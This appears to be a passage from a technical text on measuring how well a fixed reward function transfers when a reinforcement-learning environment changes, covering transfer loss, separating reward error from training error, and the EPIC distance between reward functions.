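The redesigned reward should come from the same method with the same search budget. With five seeds for each of the three trained policies, the test takes 15 training runs plus one reward search. All four policies are then scored on a success measure that was not used to produce either reward. The transfer loss is the score of the redesigned reward's policy minus that of the frozen reward's policy. For the disabled ant, with the true reward in place of a redesigned one, the loss is 315.5 − 130.3 = 185.2.

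A large loss can come from the reward or from the training, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a policy's score isn't enough to tell which. To separate the two, the tester can use the frozen reward to score the policy trained on the redesigned reward. If that policy earns more frozen reward than the policy trained on the frozen reward, training failed to find behaviour that scores higher under the frozen reward. If it earns less but does better on the success measure, the frozen reward gives higher scores to the wrong behaviour in the new environment.

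Gleave and colleagues also propose EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training a policy. It ignores differences that never affect the optimal policy, such as potential-based shaping. It also gives an upper bound on how much worse an optimal policy for one reward can do under the other than that reward's own optimal policy, even with different dynamics. It could help designers decide which changes to test fully, if they have a trusted reward for comparison.

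The success measure may need to change along with the environment. Otherwise it can leave out the same new hazards as the unchanged reward, such as a glass in the robot's way.
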